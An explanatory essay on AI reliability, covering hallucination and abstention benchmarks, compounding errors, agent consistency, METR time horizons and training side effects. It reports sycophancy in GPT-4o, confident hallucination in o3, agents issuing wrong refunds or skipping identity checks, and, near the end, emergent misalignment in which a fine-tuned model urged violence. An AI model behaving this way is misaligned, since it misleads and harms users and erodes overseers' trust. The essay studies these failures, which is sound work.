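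The 4% is also for Carbon's medium reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 11% at high reasoning, with 58% of questions answered correctly. The rate applies to the other 42% of questions, and 11% of 42% is 4.6%, so Carbon stated a falsehood on about one question in 22. This is close to the 4.2% in the news report only by coincidence, because the two figures come from different settings and calculations. If Carbon's accuracy was similar at medium reasoning, it stated a falsehood on fewer than 2% of all questions at that setting.

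The table shows how four models, at high or maximum reasoning, would answer 100 questions. The accuracy, hallucination rates and main scores come from Artificial Analysis. The other figures are approximate because they are calculated from these published figures, which are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if it costs 9 |
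|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 37 | 11% | 54 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 50 | 4% | 46 | 29 |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus, yet it states fewer falsehoods. It knows more, so it has fewer questions left on which to hallucinate, and those are presumably harder. A low rate also needn't mean that a model knows much, since a program that always abstained would get 0%. The third-lowest rate on the current results page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. On the older version of the test, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page was 1%, for another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B.

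The ranking depends heavily on how much a wrong answer is penalized. If a wrong answer cancels out one right answer, Fable is clearly the best of the four and Argon the worst. If it cancels out nine, Argon comes first and Fable scores below zero, so a user would be better off with no answers than with Fable's. A person settling a pub argument might sensibly want Fable, while a pharmacist checking a dose from memory might want Argon, plus a reference book for the half of the questions it doesn't answer. The ranking might also change if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

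Google's recent models illustrate the trade. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon, against 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. When Carbon followed, accuracy rose by 10 points on the new version, and the hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%. (Argon's own fall from 15% to 4% reflects the change of questions and not an improvement in the model, so rates from the two versions aren't comparable.)

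Models have become better at answering correctly, as well as more cautious. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in late 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a main score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, the best score on that version was 44. Abstaining can raise a negative score only to zero, and the rest of the rise to 44 has to come from right answers, so models must have learned a good deal more or become much better at recalling what they know. Leaked questions probably don't explain the recent scores, since 86 models did almost equally well on the public and private questions in version 1.1.

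Test designers have also begun to do some of what OpenAI asked for. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in its overall Intelligence Index and gives not hallucinating 5%. The incentive is small compared with the rest of the index, much of which consists of pass-or-fail tasks.

Users still can't tell from an error rate which answers are false. Carbon answers about 63 of every 100 questions, and four or five of those answers are wrong. According to the theory, errors are more likely on facts that rarely appear in text, but it can't predict which of the 63 answers are false. Researchers have also traced some hallucinations to a circuit inside the model, which is a different kind of explanation. Training a model to abstain probably makes the remaining falsehoods harder to spot, because it removes low-confidence guesses and leaves confident ones, which users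 are less likely to question.

### Errors that build within an answer

AA-Omniscience tests models on separate questions, but people often ask chatbots for several paragraphs. Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that wrongly states that a scientist studied in Vienna may go on to invent a Viennese supervisor.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied this in eleven open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote long factual answers, which Chakrabarti split into separate claims, checking whether evidence supported each one. Chakrabarti then estimated the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and the relative increase in that share by the end.

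On LongFact++, one of Chakrabarti's three benchmarks, 63% of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer, and that share rose by 14% over the course of the answer. The largest model started at 11%, but its share rose by 153%. Larger models in the other two families also started better and mostly deteriorated faster. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable.

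His own numbers don't support that if "reliable" means less likely to be wrong. A rise of 14% takes the smallest model from 63% to about 72%, while a rise of 153% takes the largest from 11% to about 28%. The largest model is therefore much less likely to be wrong at the end of its answer than the smallest is at the start. Relative rises also exaggerate the contrast, because a model that is nearly always wrong has little room to get worse. His headline figure, a 39-fold growth in deterioration, apparently comes from a benchmark on which the smaller model started with 90% of its claims unsupported, so that model could not have deteriorated by more than 11%. But the larger model on LongFact++ also deteriorates more in absolute terms, by 17 percentage points against 9, so the effect is not just an artefact of the measure.

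Chakrabarti also found that larger Qwen3 models make unsupported claims less often, but that those claims cluster more. In the smallest model, 74% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, and the rate was 1.08 times as high after an unsupported claim. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate was 29% after a supported claim and 1.71 times as high, or about half, after an unsupported one.

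Difficult topics could produce the same pattern, since a model that gets one fact about an obscure person wrong will probably get others wrong too. To allow for this, Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. He also had a stronger model check each step as six of the models wrote, steering them away from words on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. This is good evidence that some later errors depend on how the answer has gone so far. The method is less useful as a remedy, because anyone with access to the stronger model could ask it instead.

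The follow-on errors were also harder to detect. One common detector, semantic entropy, samples several answers from a model and flags a possible error if their meanings differ. Its signal was 28% to 34% weaker on unsupported claims that came right after another unsupported claim than on the first one in a run. The follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common. Once the false premise is in the text, the model continues from it consistently, so its answers vary less.

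It is not yet known whether this carries over to frontier models. They also build on their own earlier output, which is a reason to expect some compounding. But besides being larger than Chakrabarti's models, many of them reason before they answer, which gives them a chance to catch a false premise, and in everyday use they can often search the web. Majumdar's theory also suggests that checks along the way matter, because in the theory a verifier that corrects the text at intervals limits how far errors accumulate. However, the theory puts free-form writing among the tasks where errors accumulate most, so compounding may persist longest in long answers. The effect grew between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but that is too weak a basis for predicting its size in much larger models with different training. A direct test would be to ask frontier models for long accounts of obscure people, with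 and without search, and see whether the false claims still come in clusters.

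## Does a more accurate model fail more predictably?

Suppose two AI agents each complete 90% of the tasks a company gives them. The first always fails at the same 10% of tasks. The second has a 10% chance of failing at any task, each time it tries. Staff will soon learn which tasks the first agent fails at and do those themselves. They can't do the same with the second agent, because it will probably succeed if it retries a task it failed.

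Outcome consistency measures this difference. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the outcome is always the same and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 because p is either 1 or 0 on every task. The second scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on every task, and its chance of succeeding five times in a row on a given task is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

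The second agent can still be the better one. Its chance of failing five times in a row is 1 in 100,000, so if software can check each result, as tests do for much computer code, a company can let the agent retry until it succeeds. The first agent will keep failing the tasks it is bad at, however often it retries. Consistency also isn't worth much on its own, since an agent that fails every task gets a perfect consistency score of 1.

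Accuracy does set a minimum for consistency. At a given accuracy, the average of (2p − 1)² is lowest when the success rate is the same on every task, so the second agent has the lowest possible score at 90%. The minimum is 0.96 at 99% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0 at 50%. An extremely accurate agent therefore has to be consistent, but one that succeeds at half or three quarters of its tasks may be as consistent as the first agent or much less consistent than the second.

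### Fifteen agents, five runs per task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or pays refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

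Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, injected faults into the agents' tools with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. GPT-4o judged whether the agents had broken rules, for example by issuing wrong refunds or skipping identity checks.

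Accuracy rose steadily over these two years of releases. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has scores for the same 15 agents. The newest of these agents run on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't yet cover the models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, so it doesn't show whether reliability still lags behind accuracy.

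The table groups the tracker's agents by accuracy and gives the range of scores in each group. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Accuracy | Agents | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Telling successes from failures | Keeping to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–28% | 3 | 0.69–0.80 | 0.36–0.56 | 0.54–0.59 | 0.67–0.86 |
| 44–53% | 5 | 0.55–0.73 | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.68 | 0.90–0.97 |
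| 62–71% | 3 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.74–0.89 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.94–0.96 |
| 75–80% | 4 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.80–0.93 | 0.54–0.75 | 0.94–0.99 |

Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all models. The four most accurate agents have the highest scores, but the least accurate, at 17% accuracy, comes next with 0.80. The consistency formula would produce roughly this pattern by itself, because agents that nearly always fail or nearly always succeed have little room to vary, while those that succeed about half the time have the most. A model's consistency can therefore get worse for a while simply because it has started to solve tasks it used to fail.

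Even the most accurate agent has a consistency of 0.85, which means that over five runs it both succeeded and failed on between 16% and 23% of the tasks. Using only five runs also makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. The second agent in the opening example would score about 0.71 on average over five runs instead of 0.64, because it would often succeed five times in a row by luck.

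The comparison between old and new models may be slightly unfair to the new ones. Where possible, the team set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of each token, to zero. Outcomes still varied, which the team attributes to causes such as rounding differences and server load. But developers don't let users change the temperature of reasoning models, so these ran at their default settings, which may have added randomness. Reasoning models were still more reliable overall than the others, though not more consistent on τ-bench. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

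Agents also varied in how they worked. They chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders, and the amount of computation they used on the same task varied widely, especially on GAIA. This makes costs hard to predict and failures hard to reconstruct, even if the final result is usually right.

Calibration has improved noticeably, and the Claude models did particularly well. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to be less overconfident. But some of the improvement could come from accuracy rising to match confidence that was already high. An agent that reports 85% confidence after every task would score 0.32 for calibration at 17% accuracy and 0.95 at 80% accuracy, without getting any better at recognizing its own failures.

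A better test is whether an agent is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. The researchers call this discrimination. They measure it as the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated, and in some of the most recent models it got worse. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80%, scores only 0.54. Its users can expect it to fail about one task in five, but its stated confidence barely helps them tell which tasks failed.

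Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, although the tests covered only some of the disruptions that agents meet in practice. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search. There are fewer ways to go wrong on τ-bench, and most leading models performed almost as well there when the instructions were reworded.

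The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and serious violations were rare. But 26 customer-service tasks are too few to establish how rare, and GPT-4o, the 2024 model that judged the violations, could have made errors that affect the count.

In these tests, more accurate models followed the rules better and gave more realistic estimates of their overall chances of success, so reliability has not stalled in every respect. But they have improved much less at flagging the particular tasks they are about to get wrong.

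### Fewer refusals, more plausible mistakes

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 Nature paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, suggested that progress was making failures harder to notice. It compared older and newer models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The older models often avoided questions. Larger models that developers had trained further on human feedback answered far more of them, but many of the extra answers were plausible but wrong. People checking the answers often missed these errors.

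Zhou and colleagues also found no level of difficulty below which a model could be trusted not to err. Models improved most on hard questions but still made mistakes on easy ones, so a user couldn't infer from a correct answer to a hard question that the model would get easy ones right.

The drop in avoidance now looks more like a result of how developers trained those models than an inevitable effect of scaling. Newer models such as gpt-5-thinking-mini and Gemini 4 Carbon often abstain, although Claude Fable 5.2 still guesses more often than it abstains.

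The finding that models have no safe zone has held up better. The Princeton results are consistent with this, since discrimination on open-ended tasks is poor even in very capable agents. Abstaining is also easier on a factual quiz than on a long task, where an agent may have made its mistake twenty steps before anyone asks how confident it is.

### Could enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

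A perfect model would also be reliable, because it would succeed every time and could state total confidence and be right. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in an appendix, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so reliability still needs to be measured separately. They also expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. In the meantime, two models with the same accuracy can fail very differently. Of the two agents at the start of this section, only one lets a developer find the tasks it fails and put guardrails around them.

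The objection is stronger for consistency than the reply implies, because the lowest possible consistency score rises quickly with accuracy. An agent that is 99% accurate cannot be very inconsistent. Discrimination has no such minimum, so the same agent can be just as confident when it fails, and users who have seen a long run of successes will have less reason to check.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that an agent acting on its own where the stakes are high should be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day makes about ten errors a day at 99% accuracy, and one every hundred days at 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level. They concede that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if the current trend continued in a straight line, but they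 don't expect it to, because they think that going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. That seems sensible, but it is a judgement that their experiments didn't test.

The post's consistency figures, 30% to 75%, are out of date. The preprint's formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. Before publishing the final version, the team corrected the formula and closed several loopholes that let agents find the answers to GAIA's tasks. The general finding that reliability lagged behind accuracy held after both changes.

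Users need an agent to be more reliable when it does more without supervision. Rabanser and colleagues call work augmentation if a person reviews it before it takes effect, as with suggested code, and automation if the agent's output is the final action, as with a customer-service bot that issues refunds. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system.

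Autonomy also gives errors more chances to build up. If an agent needs ten steps to finish a job and gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete all ten without an error only about 35% of the time. A person who checks every step can catch a mistake before it affects later steps, but people often misjudge when a model is right, and reviewing everything may take as long as doing the work. Some unattended jobs need less reliability because mistakes can be undone. For example, an agent that sorts files overnight can be less reliable if somebody can reverse its changes in the morning than if it can delete the only copy.

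### Repeated mistakes and random ones

Repeating a task can also show whether a model makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know how very capable models will fail. They might consistently pursue something their developers didn't intend, or they might behave erratically and pursue nothing in particular. To distinguish these, the researchers split a model's error into two parts:

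error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, so it captures mistakes that the model repeats. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead ran one trained model on the same question at least 30 times. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model repeats the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors are entirely random.

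Suppose a model gets a task right 60% of the time, and a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. The model's average is 0.6 and the target is 1, so the bias is 0.4 and bias squared is 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Bias squared and variance add up to 0.40, the model's error rate. Incoherence is the variance's share of that error, 0.24/0.40 = 0.6. Of the two agents that succeed 90% of the time, the one that always fails at the same tasks has an incoherence of 0, and the other has an incoherence of 0.9.

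The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about how a model would behave in safety-related situations. The team also trained small models on an artificial task, imitating an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

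In every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because models think longer about hard questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question, dividing them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly more incoherent.

The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy MMLU questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In the artificial problem, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance. They seem to have learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

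The team averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same, as statistical theory predicts. In the example above, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and leave the 0.16 from bias unchanged.

Averaging helps only with random errors, and a majority vote can lower accuracy. If a model is right 60% of the time and always gives the same answer when it is wrong, the majority of five runs will be right about 68% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. A company also can't easily average actions such as paying a refund, though it can ask the model five times whether the customer deserves one before paying.

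Raising the limit on reasoning in the models' settings also made errors slightly less incoherent in every model except Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the finding about longer reasoning. A higher limit may give a model more chances to correct its mistakes, while an attempt may run unusually long for its question because the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

### Does incoherence rise because models get better?

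In the worked example, the incoherence and the success rate are both 0.6. For a single right-or-wrong task with success rate p, variance is p(1 − p) and total error is 1 − p, so incoherence, the ratio of the two, always equals p. If a model improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5.

Over a set of tasks, the same arithmetic can produce both of the trends that the team found for larger models, even if the larger model is simply better in each case. If a small model always fails ten hard tasks, its incoherence is 0. A larger model that solves five of them half the time and never solves the rest has an incoherence of 0.17. On ten easy tasks, a small model that succeeds 80% of the time at nine and never at the tenth has an incoherence of 0.51. If the larger model always solves the nine and still always fails the tenth, its incoherence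 is 0.

This shows only that improvement alone could explain the results for scale. The team's main measure for multiple-choice questions uses a different error formula, based on the probabilities a model gives each option, but squared error and a simple right-or-wrong version produced similar patterns. With several options, a model can also be wrong in several ways. Under squared error, a model that guesses at random among four options has an incoherence of 0.5, even though it is right only a quarter of the time.

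That explanation works less well for the finding about longer reasoning. Models succeed less often on harder questions, but on right-or-wrong tasks a lower success rate would make errors more coherent, not less. The team also found that long and short attempts at the same question were about equally accurate.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation for that comparison. A long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the answer options than a short one. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions rather than the models. This may not matter much to a user, since an unusually long attempt would be a warning sign either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict how future models will fail on different tasks.

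The strongest criticism is of what the paper infers about dangerous AI. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that in most of the experiments larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. He also objects to measuring incoherence as a proportion. A model that made very few errors would count as highly incoherent if those errors were random, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. A commenter adds that in some games the best strategy is to play at random, so a perfect player would look incoherent.

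A member of the paper's team replied that some of these points were right and that parts of the writing had overstated the implications. The reply suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and distinguishes this property from the number of errors a model makes and from whether errors within a single answer go together. Chakrabarti's study was closer to the last of these. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent, and call the link between incoherence and longer reasoning their most robust finding. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* also objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

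Despite these criticisms, the measure still largely works as a description of mistakes, which is why it is relevant to unexplained failures. A random error is easier to catch, because running the task again will often give a different answer, but harder to investigate, because a developer may not be able to reproduce it. A repeated error is harder to catch, because getting the same wrong answer five times looks reassuring to a user. But a developer who learns of the error can reproduce it on demand.

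### What success half the time leaves out

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents combines both kinds of error. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time the experts took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work unattended.

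Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable results, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A 50% success rate could mean that a model always solves half of the tasks and never the rest, or that it has an even chance on each. METR's data for GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, fall between the two. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do or whether the model detected it.

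It also doesn't cover work that software can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons are much shorter when measured at 80% success instead of 50%. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. The older model o3 had an 80% horizon of 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. METR has found very similar trends at the two success rates. If GPT-5's ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours.

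METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If we fit the kind of curve METR uses to GPT-5's two horizons, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. The data are weakest at that level, so this figure only illustrates how fast the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

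Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives a reason to distrust the short end of the curve in particular. It reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore lengthen a horizon a great deal within that range, which is where the 80% horizons of 2025 fell. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found the doubling time much more robust than the horizons. For example, accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

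Real work seems to be much harder for agents than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam also gives a higher ratio of 133, based on an estimate that the leading models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because METR's best 50% horizon two months later was 27 hours. The smaller ratios are still large. Some of the gap may arise because nobody could complete some of the company tasks, an objection Naam discusses, or because staff's instructions to agents are vaguer than those in a benchmark.

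Models do become more reliable on tasks of a fixed length under this trend, though. If the shape of GPT-5's curve still applies, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 25-minute tasks about 97% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Users will notice this improvement only if they keep giving the model 25-minute tasks. If they move on to the longest tasks it can sometimes do, it will fail about half the time, as earlier models did at their own limits.

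## Does refinement remove odd failures or replace them with new ones?

Further training removes many faults, but it can also create them. In late 2025, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins more and more often, and it eventually traced the habit to how it had trained the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the behaviour grew, spread and outlasted the first attempts to remove it.

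### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI first clearly saw that ChatGPT was using the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more often. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the increase especially alarming at the time.

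A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the mentions rose more sharply, and OpenAI looked at where they came from. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses.

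The prompt explained only part of this. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same task that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, favouring the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain goblins, and the model starts writing about goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's outputs as examples in later training, which makes it even more likely to write about goblins. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls,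 ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Finding the cause took roughly four to six months. OpenAI gives no date for the diagnosis, but it retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 and published its account on 29 April. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the diagnosis, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore told the model in its Codex instructions to avoid mentioning goblins. The account came too early to show whether the changes to training worked.

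OpenAI also doesn't explain why its model mentioned creatures such as goblins in the first place. A reward can make a habit more common only if the model already shows it now and then. Nor does OpenAI explain why a signal meant to reward nerdiness gave higher scores to creatures than to other kinds of playful language. Users had noticed goblins months before the blog post that one theory blamed, which called GPT-5 a "research goblin". OpenAI would need to understand these causes to predict the next tic, though not to choose a repair for this one.

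### Flattery from thumbs-up ratings

OpenAI dealt with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 much faster. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on a Thursday, and by Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. They could do this without explaining the fault because they still had a version without it. OpenAI couldn't reverse the goblin habit as easily, because it had built up over several generations of models.

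OpenAI's explanation was tentative. The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory, fresher data, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

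The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update on the strength of the good results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the other results were good.

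For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. A model trained on such a score might do well on this test without changing much elsewhere, so early measurements on real traffic are better evidence. In that traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users, a large improvement in about three months. But Queen and Zou's retest of later models found that one form of sycophancy, praising what the user already likes, had become stronger.

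*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) offers a reason why average sycophancy can fall while pockets of it remain or new ones appear. The study followed 30 open models through training, using 741 saved versions. Each version read a short moral story followed by a verdict, presented as its own earlier answer. A user then disagreed without giving any evidence. Most of the models already tended to give way before training on feedback began. Later training typically raised or lowered the average by about 11 percentage points.

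Later training had a much bigger effect on which questions a model abandoned its verdict on. Models built from the same pretrained base but refined differently abandoned their verdicts on different questions. So a developer could retrain a model and lower its average sycophancy, but the new version could still abandon verdicts that the old one kept. The experiment counts abandoning a wrong verdict the same as abandoning a right one, so it measures how easily a model changes its verdict more than how much harm the change does.

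OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode may have contributed to the goblins. In its first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised more personalisation features to give users greater control over how ChatGPT behaves. The Nerdy personality was part of one such feature. The link is loose, since OpenAI might well have offered personalities anyway.

### Why o3 made more things up

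In the same month as the GPT-4o update, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model. It hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* gives results on PersonQA and SimpleQA. The last column below shows how many of 100 questions remain after subtracting both published rates, assuming each rate is a share of all questions.

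| Test | Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 |

On that assumption, o3 answered 29 more PersonQA questions than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. The extra answers seem to reflect somewhat more knowledge and much more guessing. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, the two models score fairly close, with 31 for o1 and 26 for o3. A user who needs to trust each answer would be much better off with o1.

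OpenAI similarly said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones, but that more research was needed to understand the cause. This does not explain why training made o3 so ready to answer. Tests that reward guessing are an obvious possible cause, but for o3 that is a conjecture.

The problem still shrank quickly between o3 and GPT-5's reasoning model, which were released less than four months apart. On prompts typical of ChatGPT, with web browsing available, the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning model than for o3, and 78% fewer responses contained a major error. On SimpleQA, without the web, the error rate fell much less, from 46% to 40%. (The o3 figure is from OpenAI's later measurement, which was slightly better than its first.)

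Later refinement didn't always reduce errors. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to handle conversations with distressed users better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card Sensitive Conversations* shows that the hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52% after the update. Few users would notice a three-point increase, but hallucination got worse even though the update wasn't aimed at it.

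### Insecure code and broadly harmful answers

Researchers have also produced a much nastier version of the goblin effect, in which training on one narrow task changes a model's behaviour almost everywhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. The team found this by accident, according to Li, Dai and colleagues in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

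The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 that it had registered in advance. The lower figure better reflects how often the model misbehaved. When the team trained a model on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared, which suggested that the implied intent mattered more than the code.

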